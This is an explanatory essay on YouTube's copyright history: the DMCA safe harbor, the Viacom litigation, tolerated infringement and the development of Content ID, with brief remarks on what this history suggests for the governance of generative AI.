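# From tolerated infringement to content matching: what video platforms' history suggests about AI governance

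## Copyright, user uploads and the safe harbor

A video-sharing platform stores videos that the public uploads and plays them to anyone who asks. YouTube is the best known. Three former PayPal employees founded it in February 2005 and sold it to Google in November 2006 for $1.65 billion in stock, according to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012). Users uploaded some television clips, football matches and pop songs that belonged to other people. The copyright owners, or rights holders, objected and in several cases sued. A 1998 US law let such services avoid paying damages, chiefly by removing specific items on request. In 2007 YouTube launched Content ID, which automatically compares uploads with files that rights holders supply.

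Developers of generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video on request, have since trained their systems on huge numbers of works they did not license. People who work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how companies build and use AI, now ask whether these developers' dealings with rights holders will follow the same course as YouTube's.

### What copyright covers

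Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights, including the rights to copy, adapt, perform and distribute it. A song usually involves two such works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* distinguishes the composition, meaning the music and any lyrics, from the sound recording, which is one fixed performance. The composition's authors are the composer and lyricist, while the recording's author is the performer, the record producer or both. In the Office's example, Adele and Paul Epworth wrote "Rolling in the Deep", and a recording of Aretha Franklin singing it is a separate work.

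A music publisher often controls the composition, and a record label controls the recording. Someone who uploads Franklin's recording therefore needs permission from both, while someone who films herself singing the song at a piano uses only the composition.

A plaintiff who wins a copyright suit may choose statutory damages, a sum set within a legal range, without proving actual loss. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 per work if the infringement is willful. Because damages are counted per work, the total can be very large for a service with many users. When Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox over 10,017 works, the maximum was about $1.5 billion. The jury awarded $1 billion, but the award was overturned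 on appeal.

Some unlicensed copying is lawful in the US under the fair use defense. Judges decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. In the 1984 case over Sony's Betamax video recorder, the Supreme Court accepted that viewers who taped a whole program at home to watch later were making fair use of it. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit rejected the fair use defense for people sharing music files. Napster's users also copied whole works, but they offered them to millions of strangers and got free music they would otherwise have had to buy. The same material can therefore be lawful to copy in one setting and unlawful in another. A critic's video that quotes thirty seconds of a film has a far better claim to fair use than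 a video that only shows the scene.

### Who copies and who answers for it

The person who copies a work without permission is the direct infringer. On a video platform, that person is usually hard to find and has little money, so rights holders prefer to sue the service. They can argue that the service itself makes copies. YouTube's software, for instance, makes one or more exact copies of each upload, then further copies in a format suited to streaming. Rights holders can also argue that the service is secondarily liable, meaning responsible for someone else's infringement. US judges, not Congress, developed the two forms of secondary liability.

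Contributory liability depends on fault. For decades the lower courts asked whether the defendant knew of the infringing activity and materially contributed to it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court replaced that test with a narrower one in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A service provider is now liable only if it intended people to infringe with its service, so knowing that some customers infringe is no longer enough. A rights holder can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

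Vicarious liability applies to a defendant that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it, even if the defendant does not know about the particular act. Courts have applied it to the owner of an entertainment venue where musicians played songs without a license. The Cox ruling did not address this doctrine.

In its early years, YouTube was subject to the older, stricter test for contributory infringement. A company that knew of a particular pirated clip and left it online ran a serious risk of liability.

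### The conditions of section 512(c)

Congress dealt with that risk in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It left the judge-made doctrines unchanged and added four safe harbors, rules that free an online service from damages if it meets certain conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the law as a "grand bargain" between content producers and internet companies, in which the companies gained this protection and agreed to cooperate against infringement.

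Section 512(c) of the copyright title of the U.S. Code is the safe harbor that matters for video platforms. It covers material that a service stores "at the direction of a user" and removes liability for damages, costs and attorneys' fees. A judge can still order a service to close an infringer's account or block access to particular material. A service is not required to meet the harbor's conditions. If it misses one, it loses this protection, but a rights holder must still prove infringement against it.

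The most disputed condition concerns knowledge. A service loses protection if it has actual or red-flag knowledge of infringing material on its system and fails to remove it promptly. Actual knowledge is subjective, meaning that the people running the service know the material infringes. Red-flag knowledge is awareness of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. Rights holders argued that general awareness of widespread piracy should count as a red flag, but the Second Circuit rejected this in the Viacom case, reasoning that a company can promptly remove an item only if it knows which item to remove. Congress required services to remove material "expeditiously" but did not define how fast that is. The boundary between the two kinds of knowledge has also remained unclear, and the U.S. Copyright Office recommended in a 2020 letter that Congress clarify it.

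A service loses the safe harbor if it receives a financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. This test closely resembles vicarious liability and is awkward to apply to hosts, because every host can delete the files it stores. If that power alone counted as control, any host that earned money from infringing clips would lose the harbor because it could remove them, which the harbor itself requires.

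A service must also respond promptly to proper notices from rights holders. It must name an agent to receive them, both on its own site and in the Copyright Office's public directory.

To keep the safe harbor, a service must adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", tell its users about the policy and reasonably carry it out. Congress did not set a number of strikes. Cox's policy exposed a subscriber to termination after 13 notices, but by Sony's count Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement over about two years in which it received 163,148 notices. An earlier appeals ruling had found that Cox lacked a reasonable policy in practice, so Cox went to trial without the safe harbor.

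Finally, a service does not have to monitor its system or look for infringement to be protected, which leaves the searching to rights holders. This rule mattered more as platforms grew. By March 2010, YouTube's users were uploading more than 24 hours of video every minute, and watching all of it would have required at least 1,440 people at any given moment. The European Union has since required more of large platforms under Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive.

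The one exception to the hands-off rule is that services must accommodate "standard technical measures" for identifying or protecting works, if copyright owners and service providers developed them by broad consensus in an open process and anyone can use them on reasonable terms. Content ID does not qualify, since YouTube built it for its own site and admits only the rights holders it approves, and section 512 did not require YouTube to build it.

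### One notice from start to finish

Notice and takedown is the procedure for removing a specific item. Suppose a record label finds a video that contains a minute of Franklin's recording. The uploader, a music critic, talks over parts of it.

The label sends its notice to the platform's agent. The notice must identify the recording, give enough information to locate the video, and include a signature and contact details. It must also state that the label believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized, and that the notice is accurate. Only the statement that the sender is authorized to act for the owner is made under penalty of perjury. If the notice falls well short of these requirements, a court may not treat it as evidence that the platform knew about the video. But when a faulty notice still identifies the work and the video and gives a way to reach the sender, this rule protects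 the platform only if it tries to contact the sender or otherwise helps correct the notice.

The platform takes the video down and promptly tells the critic. She believes her commentary is fair use, so she sends a counter-notice. In it she must swear, under penalty of perjury, that she believes in good faith the removal was a mistake, give her name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the label and says that it will restore the video in 10 business days.

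Unless the platform's agent then hears that the label has sued to restrain the critic, the platform must put the video back between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice. A platform that follows these steps is protected from lawsuits by the critic over the removal and by the label over the restoration.

Even if the critic is in the right, she loses the video for at least two weeks and has to give her home address to a company that may sue her. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice owes damages to those it injures, but an honest mistake does not meet that standard. Removal is nearly always the safer choice for the platform. Rights holders, on the other hand, complain that they must find and report each copy themselves. In 2020, after a long review, the U.S. Copyright Office described the system as "unbalanced" in *Copyright Office Releases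 Report on Section 512* and criticized, among other things, how specific a takedown notice has to be and how services handle repeat infringers.

### Why Napster and Grokster lost

Napster was one of two music-sharing companies that had tested the limits of secondary liability before YouTube opened to the public. It kept a central index of song files, which stayed on its users' computers. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster would probably lose at trial because it knew of specific infringing files, could have blocked the people supplying them, and stood to profit from the users those files attracted. The record industry had reported more than 12,000 infringing files to the company. The court left Napster's safe-harbor defense for the trial.

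Grokster and a similar company, StreamCast, gave away software that worked without any central index, so they could not see which files people copied. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005) because they had set out to promote infringement. They had sought Napster's former users, sold advertising that became more valuable as copying grew, and never tried to filter out copyrighted files.

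A hosting service keeps files on its own servers, which puts it closer to the copying than Napster was. Its legal position was still better, because its storage fits the wording of section 512(c) and it can delete a clip for everyone once it receives a notice. YouTube also presented itself as a place for personal videos and required users to promise not to upload other people's work, which made it harder to portray as another Grokster.

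The Cox ruling has weakened the threat of liability that made the safe harbor valuable. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the ruling as apparently rejecting the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which Napster failed. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the outcome but not the majority's reasoning, warned that the ruling "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence" for internet access providers. The majority replied that Congress had created defenses in 1998, not new liability. Hosts have more reason than access providers to keep meeting the safe harbor's conditions, because they can still face direct and vicarious claims.

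### How a generative model uses copies

Generative AI involves copying at two stages, training and output. To train a model, a developer collects huge amounts of text, images, audio or video, much of it from the open web, and stores copies on its own machines. For a language model, software splits the text into short fragments called tokens, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. After each round, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token more likely. Many image and video models instead learn to remove random noise that software has added to pictures.

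A trained model consists of parameters and does not contain the original files, but it can sometimes reproduce a work almost exactly, especially one that appeared many times in the training data.

A language model answers a user's prompt token by token, while an image model typically starts from noise and refines it into a picture. Most results match no single existing work, but some repeat a long passage or show a recognizable film character. The question is then whether the user or the company did the copying. If a court decides the user did, any liability the company has is secondary, and the Congressional Research Service expects the Cox ruling to make secondary liability suits against AI companies harder to win.

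When training a model, the developer itself chooses the works and makes the copies, so rights holders can sue it as a direct infringer. Its main defense in the United States is fair use. Section 512(c) is unlikely to help, because the developer did not store those copies at a user's direction.

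## What YouTube knew: tolerance and the Viacom case

YouTube would lose its safe harbor if its staff knew of specific infringing clips and left them up. Viacom, the media company behind MTV, Comedy Central and Paramount Pictures, sued in 2007, alleging that they had. The case ran for seven years and made the founders' emails public. Those emails are the best evidence of how a young platform handled material that it knew, in a general way, to be unlicensed.

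### Tolerance and its neighbors

Tolerated infringement is unlicensed use that a platform or rights holder knows about in general and leaves in place. Tolerance is easily confused with other states of mind that have different legal consequences. Suppose that in early 2006 a fan uploads five minutes of *The Daily Show*, a Viacom program.

If nobody at YouTube knows that users post television clips, the company is ignorant and keeps its protection. If the staff know that the site is full of such clips but have never come across a particular one, and wait for Viacom to complain, they are tolerating infringement. If a manager strongly suspects that this clip is pirated and tells her team not to open it so that nobody can say they knew, she is willfully blind, and a court may treat her as if she had watched it.

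Inducement involves active encouragement. In his 2013 opinion, Judge Louis Stanton, who heard the Viacom case in the federal trial court in New York, gave the example of a man named Fung. Fung urged his users to upload and download particular copyrighted works and helped them burn films to DVD, and he lost his safe harbor.

The *Daily Show* clip doesn't infringe copyright if Viacom's marketing staff posted it or agreed to the upload. That is hard for a platform to determine, because a permitted clip and a pirated one can be the same file.

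### Why owners left clips up

Rights holders had their own reasons for tolerating infringement, which the legal scholar Tim Wu described in *Does YouTube Really Have Legal Problems?* (2006), a Slate article about Google's purchase of the site. He used the term "tolerated use" for use that is technically illegal but that the owner puts up with for the publicity. Wu argued that notice and takedown suited these owners because they could leave a clip up while it built an audience and take it down whenever they chose. YouTube had just removed 30,000 files at the request of a Japanese authors' group.

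A year later, in Slate's *Tolerated Use* (2007), Wu traced this ambivalence to a split inside media companies between lawyers, who want control, and marketers, who want exposure. The band Guyz Nite had made a music video from clips of the three *Die Hard* films. Lawyers at 20th Century Fox ordered YouTube to take it down. Fox's marketing department then offered to pay the band to put it back, and the studio invited the band to the premiere of the fourth film. NBC first told YouTube to remove its clips and later began supplying them. Viacom sued, which Wu thought was risky because winning might remove Viacom's clips from YouTube and leave those of its competitors.

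An owner can also change what it tolerates. In 2001 Warner Bros. sent threatening letters to teenagers who ran Harry Potter fan sites. By 2007 the woman who ran a leading fan site was receiving invitations to the film premieres, but sites with erotic stories or unlicensed T-shirts still got orders to stop.

Lawrence Lessig, a Stanford law professor, objected to Wu that if fan art does no harm, the law should plainly allow it, and fans should not have to depend on an owner's goodwill to escape huge damages. Wu agreed and blamed politics. He argued that media companies are few and well organized while fans are many and scattered, so Congress writes copyright law to suit the companies. The resulting law is so broad that even the companies do not want to enforce all of it.

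In *Tolerated Use*, a law review article, Wu (2008) compared the practice with earlier waves of mass infringement, which had usually ended in compulsory licenses that let anyone use a work for a set fee. Wu thought an "opt-in" system was emerging, in which the owner opts in to enforcement. For users this is an opt-out system, because the use continues until the owner objects.

A platform can therefore infer very little from an owner's silence. YouTube's lawyers stressed this point, arguing that the presence of a Viacom program on the site was no obvious sign of infringement because Viacom had knowingly left many clips up and had used YouTube heavily for its own marketing, some of it covert.

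### What the founders and staff wrote

YouTube's own tolerance dates from its first summer. On July 4, 2005, Chad Hurley told his co-founders, Steve Chen and Jawed Karim, that they needed to reject some Bud Light commercials. Chen asked to leave them up a little longer, and Karim replied that he had put all 28 back. In August, Hurley worried that people from Turner, CNN's parent company, might see a CNN clip of the space shuttle on the site. Chen wanted to keep it. He expected that if someone at CNN noticed and cared, a legal demand would arrive two weeks later and YouTube would then take the clip down. Karim agreed: "we can remove it once we're bigger and better known."

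By November the founders and their staff had decided to remove whole films and full television episodes but to leave up sports, commercials, news, music videos and short comedy clips. They did not want the site to look like "a dumping ground for copyrighted stuff", but they also did not want to lose traffic. In an email that Viacom reproduced in its *Opening Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2010), Chen estimated that without the obviously infringing videos, daily views would fall from 100,000 to about 20,000 or lower.

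YouTube also dropped tools that would have helped it learn of more infringement. In September 2005 it let users flag a video as copyrighted, just as they could flag pornography. Hurley soon ordered his staff to remove the option, because complaints were coming in and he feared a user's flag might count as legal notice. Maryrose Dunton, the lead product manager, stopped an engineer's work on automatic email alerts to copyright owners, which the engineer expected to finish within days.

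In February 2006 Dunton went through the most viewed, most discussed and top-rated videos and found that over 70 percent were or contained copyrighted material. She also estimated that such material accounted for 75 to 80 percent of all views. Google's financial advisers examined YouTube before the purchase and told Google's board that about 60 percent of views were of "premium" content and that only a tenth of that content was licensed.

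These figures are only a rough measure of infringement. Dunton's February count covered only the hit lists, where professional material was probably most common. Copyrighted clips were also not necessarily infringing, since owners had posted or welcomed some of them and others may have been fair use. Still, managers who believed that most of their audience came for other people's programs could hardly claim ignorance.

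Karim's report to the board in March 2006 came closest to identifying particular infringements. He listed well-known shows whose episodes and clips "can still be found" on the site that day, including *Family Guy*, *South Park*, *The Daily Show* and *Reno 911*. Viacom said it owned all but one of the shows he named. Karim wrote that YouTube had no legal duty to monitor uploads but would benefit from removing "blatantly illegal" content before anyone criticized it.

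Much of this evidence survived because Karim kept it on his own computer after he left YouTube in 2006. Hurley testified that he had lost his emails from the key period, and a search by Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, turned up 19 documents. The record is therefore incomplete, and an opponent picked out its best-known passages. Those passages are strong evidence of the founders' attitude but much weaker evidence about any particular Viacom clip.

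### The 2010 judgment

On February 2, 2007, Viacom sent YouTube a single notice covering about 100,000 videos, and YouTube removed nearly all of them by the next business day. Viacom sued anyway on March 13, asking for more than $1 billion, and eventually identified 63,497 clips. In May the English Premier League and a music publisher brought a similar suit on behalf of other copyright owners, which added about 13,500 clips.

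Both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one result. In June 2010 Judge Stanton ruled for YouTube. He accepted that a jury could find that the company had "welcomed" infringing uploads because they drew viewers and raised its advertising income, but he did not think this mattered. He wrote that general awareness of piracy gives a host at most "a statistical estimate of the chance any particular posting is infringing".

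Stanton's practical reason was that a host cannot tell by looking at a video whether the owner has licensed it, whether it is fair use, or whether the owner minds, as with Wu's tolerated uses. Viacom had also relied heavily on the Supreme Court's Grokster decision, and he answered with a 2006 email in which Viacom's own general counsel called the difference between YouTube's behavior and Grokster's "staggering".

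### Viacom's best argument

On appeal, Viacom had damning emails but needed a reading of the statute that made them legally relevant. It relied on the red-flag test, which Congress worded as awareness of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent". Viacom argued that "infringing activity" covers piracy across a site as well as a single pirated clip. If only specific clips counted, it argued, the test would be redundant, because anyone who knows of a specific infringing clip already has actual knowledge. On this view, Congress had meant to protect innocent hosts, and executives who relied on pirated clips for most of their traffic did not qualify.

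Viacom's other argument, about incentives, is harder to answer. Under Stanton's rule, a host is safest when its staff know as little as possible about individual clips. It can switch off the flags, cancel the alerts, and keep its fingerprint-matching software for companies that sign licensing deals, as Viacom accused YouTube of doing with that software. Notices often arrive too late. A clip from last night's news attracts most of its viewers within days, so a host that deletes it after two weeks loses very little, and another user may upload it again. Chen's email about CNN described almost exactly this calculation. Viacom warned that such a rule could have protected even Grokster after minor changes to its business.

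Any rule that ties a company's duties to what it knows creates a similar incentive to know less. If AI developers are responsible only for hazards they have identified, a developer that tests less will have fewer duties.

The Second Circuit rejected Viacom's reading in April 2012, mainly because a host cannot promptly remove clips it has not identified. Viacom proposed that general awareness of infringement should instead require a host to take "commercially reasonable steps". The judges found this duty too vague and inconsistent with the statute's text.

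They also explained why the red-flag test is not redundant. Actual and red-flag knowledge both concern specific infringements, but the red-flag test is objective, so a host can have red-flag knowledge without believing that the clip infringes. The congressional committees that wrote the law had illustrated the test with web directories. An editor who visits a site with "pirate" or "bootleg" in its address and then links to it has seen a red flag, even if he believed the site was legitimate. A famous photograph on a celebrity's fan page is not a red flag, because the page may have a license or a fair use defense.

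The doctrine of willful blindness partly addressed the incentive problem. YouTube could argue that section 512(m), under which hosts need not monitor their services, left no room for the doctrine. The court held that section 512(m) limits the doctrine but does not abolish it, so a host can still lose protection by deliberately avoiding confirmation that a specific item infringes.

The Second Circuit agreed with YouTube about the law, but YouTube temporarily lost its judgment. The emails about the beer commercials and the shuttle referred to particular clips, and Karim had presumably found actual episodes before he told the board that they were on the site. Because a reasonable jury could infer specific knowledge from this, the court vacated the ruling and sent the case back. Stanton had to decide whether YouTube knew of any of the clips in the suit, or had willfully blinded itself to them.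 He also had to reconsider whether YouTube had the "right and ability to control" infringement, which the court held requires "something more" than the power to delete files. The judges also held, importantly for platforms, that the safe harbor covers a host that converts and plays what users upload and automatically recommends "related" videos.

### The remand and the settlement

Viacom now had to match the emails to its list of clips, but could not. Stanton asked both sides to report, for each clip, what information had shown YouTube where the infringing video was. YouTube listed 63,060 clips and said it had never received adequate notice of any of them. Viacom conceded that neither side had "the kind of evidence that would allow a clip-by-clip assessment". The two most quotable email exchanges did not help Viacom, because they were about Bud Light commercials and CNN footage, which it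 did not own.

Viacom then argued that the gap in the evidence should count against YouTube. The safe harbor is a defense, which a defendant normally has to prove. Viacom reasoned that if YouTube could not say which clips its executives had known about, it should lose protection for all of them. The argument had some force, because YouTube had kept few of its own emails. Stanton called it "ingenious" but rejected it. He wrote that Congress had given copyright owners the job of identifying infringements, and that YouTube's quick removal of the 100,000 videos in 2007 showed that the system worked.

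Karim's report failed for a similar reason. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, more than 450 clips of the shows he named were on the site at the time. He had not recorded which ones he saw, so YouTube would have had to search for them, and section 512(m) excuses hosts from searching. At three minutes a clip, one employee could have watched all 450 in less than three working days, but Stanton's reasoning did not depend on how long the search would take. As a result, a founder's warning to the board about specific shows did YouTube less legal harm than a casual email linking to one Viacom clip might have done.

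On control, Stanton held that a host does not lose its safe harbor through "knowledge of the prevalence of infringing activity, and welcoming it." To lose it, the host must influence the infringement or take part in it. He found only two clips in the suit that YouTube's staff had featured on the home page. By YouTube's account, which Viacom did not contradict, the creators of the first had made it available on YouTube themselves, and an agent for the comedy group Human Giant had asked YouTube to feature the second. Viacom had sued over both, which supported Stanton's earlier point that a host cannot tell by looking at a video whether it was posted with permission.

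Judge Stanton granted YouTube summary judgment again in April 2013, and Viacom appealed again. In March 2014, shortly before the Second Circuit was due to hear the case, the companies settled without disclosing the terms, so no appeals court reviewed his decision about who had to prove what YouTube knew.

### How far the rule still stands

The Second Circuit took up that question in *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016). Record companies had sued Vimeo, a smaller video host, over users' videos that contained their songs, and they could show that Vimeo employees had watched some of the videos. The court held that showing an employee had seen a video with all or nearly all of a recognizable song was not enough to prove red-flag knowledge. The employee might have played only part of the video, might not know the song, or might lack the legal training to tell whether the use was fair. The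 court also held that the copyright owner must prove that the host had the disqualifying knowledge, which is close to the position Stanton had taken against Viacom.

The Vimeo case continued until January 2025, when the Second Circuit ruled for the company again. Some of Vimeo's employees had "liked", commented on or promoted videos that used well-known music. The court held that this did not establish red-flag knowledge, because the record companies had not shown that the employees knew facts making it obvious that the music was unlicensed and its use was not fair use. It also held that Vimeo did not exert "substantial influence" over its users by selecting videos to promote and restricting what they could post, so it did not have the kind of control that would disqualify it from the safe harbor.

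After these decisions, the red-flag test has little practical use in ordinary disputes over music and video clips. A copyright owner who has not sent a notice now needs something like an internal message about a specific clip, written by someone who clearly understood that it was unlawful. Such messages were rare even in YouTube's careless early months, and companies have since had good reason to discourage them. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also requires knowledge of specific infringements, as it held in a case against Veoh, another video host.

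The emails might matter differently today because, since the Cox decision, a plaintiff like Viacom would need them to prove intent, not just knowledge. It could quote Chen on the need for traffic, but Stanton found no evidence of inducement, and home videos were already a substantial lawful use of YouTube in 2006. The safe harbor remains an important defense against direct and vicarious claims, and general knowledge of infringement is not enough to forfeit it.

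## Growing first and licensing later

The lawyers in the Viacom case spent seven years arguing over what YouTube's staff had known in 2005 and 2006, and the business changed in that time. By 2010, according to YouTube's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motions for Partial Summary Judgment*, more than 1,000 rights holders were using its matching system, including several that were suing the company.

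The lesson Jonathan Rosenberg, a senior vice president at Google, drew from YouTube's rise was to "play faster and looser" until a court says no "or a deal gets struck". Viacom later quoted this in court. A company following this strategy grows on unlicensed material or untested legal ground, then settles terms with the owners once it is large.

### The stages of the pattern

The company grows before any copyright owner has agreed to anything. By September 2006 YouTube was delivering more than 100 million video views a day. A legal threat follows, and it matters more once the company has money to lose. The company then signs licenses with the largest owners, who can do it the most damage and whose catalogs its users most want. To honor those licenses it must find the licensed works among the uploads, so it builds or buys a technical control and runs it on its own terms. Finally it shares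 revenue with the owners, who have less reason to remove copies because they earn money from those that stay up.

The stages can overlap. YouTube agreed to split advertising revenue with Warner Music months before it had working software to count Warner's songs.

A service that grows first and licenses later looks much like plain piracy while it is growing. In 2006 Google's staff could not agree which of the two YouTube was, and the team behind Google Video, Google's rival upload site, called it a "rogue enabler" of content theft. The difference shows when copyright owners name their terms. Grokster had little to offer its users without free copying. YouTube removed clips on notice, could rely on a safe harbor, and could carry on with home videos and licensed programs.

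The strategy also differs from regulatory entrepreneurship. "Regulatory Entrepreneurship," a 2017 article by the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, uses the term for companies such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. These companies expand quickly, enlist their customers as a political force and try to become too big to ban. YouTube also gained safety from its size, but it did not need a new statute, because Congress had written the safe harbor seven years before the site opened. It needed permission from private copyright owners, who can sell it one contract at a time, whereas a regulator usually has to change a rule for everyone.

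### Four weeks in the autumn of 2006

YouTube signed its largest licenses about four weeks after its first serious threat. In mid-September Doug Morris, the head of Universal Music, told investors that sites like YouTube were infringers that "owe us tens of millions of dollars". Universal was the world's largest record company, and the record industry had already shut down Napster.

On September 18, Warner Music Group (2006) announced the first license between YouTube and a major label. Users could put Warner's recordings in their own videos, and the two companies would share the advertising revenue from those videos and Warner's official ones. YouTube promised to have a system for identifying content and reporting royalties by the end of the year, and Warner would release its video library to the site only when that system started. MediaPost's *YouTube, Warner Forge Music Video Deal* reported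 that YouTube was also offering the system to studios without deals to address their copyright complaints, and doubted that the system could handle 65,000 new videos a day.

Universal and Sony BMG announced similar licenses on October 9, the same day Google (2006) announced that it would buy YouTube. The New York Times later reported that the three labels had also taken small stakes in YouTube, worth up to $50 million in all, shortly before the sale.

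Three days after the announcement, Mak (2006) argued in *The Google/YouTube Deal* that Google had probably made the label deals a condition of the purchase. Mak, a music lawyer at RealNetworks, which ran a licensed subscription service, reasoned that Google's money would otherwise have drawn lawsuits from the labels. She inferred this from the timing, but Viacom's brief shows that Google was negotiating over the same risk. An early draft of the terms would have made YouTube's owners cover copyright suits up to 12.5 percent of the purchase price, or about $206 million. The founders and investors resisted, and Google accepted less.

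On the conference call about the purchase, Steve Chen said that YouTube's work on audio fingerprinting, software that recognizes a recording from a compact summary of its sound, should start to show results the next month. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, YouTube take fingerprints* observed that YouTube was doing more than the safe harbor required, which was to remove material on request, because record companies and other suppliers demanded it.

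### Did Viacom's suit produce Content ID?

YouTube was already pursuing content matching when Viacom sued it on March 13, 2007, so the dates do not support the common explanation that it built Content ID in response to the lawsuit. It tested Audible Magic, a commercial fingerprinting service, in the spring of 2006 at the suggestion of some record labels, and licensed it that October. By its own account, YouTube began background work on video matching that autumn and active development in January 2007.

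YouTube's lawyers supplied these dates in 2010, when early dates helped their client, but Warner's announcement was public six months before the suit. YouTube said in *The state of our video ID tools* (June 2007) that it had been working on better identification "for months" and was starting to test software that compared the images in uploads with copyright owners' material. It also said it had been using Audible Magic for Warner, Sony BMG and Universal since earlier that year.

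Fear of lawsuits did matter, even before Viacom sued. In March 2006 emails filed as exhibits with the Second Circuit, a Google Video manager expected to have software within one to three months that would compare the sound or images of uploads with known works. David Eun, a Google executive, urged colleagues to keep such tools up to date because complaints "could turn into lawsuits from deep pocketed content owners".

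Licensing is the most direct cause of content matching. To pay Warner a share of the advertising revenue from a wedding video, YouTube had to know that the video contained a Warner song. It could not learn this from takedown notices, because owners send them only for copies they want removed. A contract among the same exhibits shows how deals like the labels' relied on matching. Audible Magic would compare the soundtrack of each upload with the partner's recordings. If an upload matched a recording on the partner's blocked list, YouTube had to remove it within two business days in 97 percent of cases. If the matching recording was not on the list, the contract treated it as licensed for that video, even if the partner had never looked at the video.

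Advertising gave Google another reason to adopt matching. In January 2007 it stopped placing ads beside users' videos. One of its advertising executives wrote in an email that the ads had to go "for legal reasons" and that this would have "a tremendous impact on inventory", meaning the space Google had to sell. Matching could restore some of that space by identifying copyright owners, who could then agree to the ads.

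YouTube launched Video Identification, the video matching system now called Content ID, on October 15, 2007. Google said the system went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities", according to ABC News' *Google Testing YouTube Antipiracy System*. Chad Hurley wrote the following March that Google's chief executive had recently moved YouTube's focus from gaining users to making money. *Making money on YouTube with Content ID* (King, 2008) reported that by August 2008 more than 300 partners were using the tool and earning money from 90 percent of its claims, the marks it put on matched videos. King managed the product at YouTube, and the first partners had chosen to join, so the figure overstates how willing copyright owners in general were to leave copies up. Viacom, which had started supplying material only that May, wanted its programs blocked or tracked.

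Competition seems to have affected the timing and terms of the tool's launch more than the decision to build it. In February 2007 MySpace, YouTube's biggest rival, began offering copyright owners free protection using Audible Magic's technology. Audible Magic later reported in its *Motion Information Statement* (2010) that more than 30 sites with user uploads had adopted its technology since early 2007. YouTube therefore could not easily argue that filtering was impossible, at least for music.

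Three days after YouTube launched its content matching system, nine companies published a common standard for user-generated content, the UGC Principles. Disney and Microsoft had started the project, according to EDRi's *Some Internet and media companies push for principles on user content* (2007). The signers included the copyright owners Viacom, CBS and NBC Universal and the platforms MySpace, Dailymotion and Veoh. The platforms agreed to have effective filters in place by the end of 2007 and to block matched uploads before anyone could see them, unless the owner chose otherwise. In return, the owners agreed not to sue over infringing videos that got through if the platform had followed all the principles in good faith. They also agreed not to argue that a platform had lost the safe harbor by filtering. This removed a real worry for platforms, since searching their own sites may give them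 knowledge of specific infringements, which can threaten that protection.

YouTube refused to sign the principles and called such mandates "generally a bad idea", as Out-Law reported. Advanced Television's *VI to clean up YouTube* suggested that YouTube had timed the launch of its own filter to get ahead of their announcement. By then both sides accepted filtering and were competing to set its rules. If the whole industry had adopted the principles, copyright owners might have argued that the filters were "standard technical measures", which section 512 requires every host to accommodate. By not signing, YouTube kept control of its own system.

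Viacom's suit probably had its largest effect on who could use YouTube's video-matching system. Viacom said that Google's lawyers first promised video matching to all copyright owners at a court conference in July 2007. YouTube replied that it had invited Viacom to test the tool in June, on the understanding that Viacom would have full access at launch. Both dates are after the suit, but the MySpace offer and the drafting of the principles were also putting pressure on YouTube to widen access.

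### Was protection for licensees only?

Viacom accused YouTube of "high-tech extortion". It said that from early 2007 YouTube had checked uploads only against the recordings of companies that had signed licenses. Between September 2006 and June 2007 YouTube offered fingerprinting to eight large media companies, including Disney, CBS and Viacom, each time as part of a license. According to Viacom, when its talks with YouTube collapsed in February 2007, Google's general counsel declined to use the software for Viacom's programs. The software, Audible Magic, cost YouTube only $200,000 to $300,000, so expense did not justify withholding it. Owners that did not sign a license went without fingerprinting, and users could keep posting their shows.

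Dean Garfield, an official of the film studios' trade association, similarly testified that YouTube would not run a filtering trial for studios that had no licensing agreement with Google.

YouTube answered that it had never refused an owner for lack of a license and that many owners used Audible Magic only to block. It also had a technical defense, since the software could not have found Viacom's programs before April 2007, when Viacom first supplied fingerprints. In October 2006 Audible Magic's database held millions of sound recordings but no films or television shows. Viacom's own monitoring contractor had reported that Audible Magic worked poorly on television and films. YouTube also pointed out that the general counsel had ended the letter by saying the company was open to discussing Viacom's part in its tests.

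YouTube also produced a January 31, 2007 email in which Garfield told Viacom's general counsel that YouTube was willing to run a pilot on 1,000 film and television titles and to block anything the studios registered with Audible Magic. The email is hard to reconcile with Garfield's later testimony.

The evidence from early 2007 still favors Viacom's account of YouTube's policy. That February, Legalbrief's *YouTube under fire as competition circles* described media companies' anger at a proposal to offer the tools only to firms with distribution deals. YouTube responded that identifying owners was not automatic and needed its partners' cooperation, which did not answer the complaint. In its June post, YouTube mentioned only "music partners" as users of Audible Magic. The companies that wrote the October principles also explicitly required matching "regardless of whether" the platform had a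 license from the owner.

YouTube has the better case on Content ID itself. In the agreement of February 1, 2008, Viacom stated that it did not license its content and chose "only to block or track" it. Viacom then took until May to deliver its reference files, the copies that the system compares with uploads. By Viacom's account, YouTube stopped withholding protection that same month.

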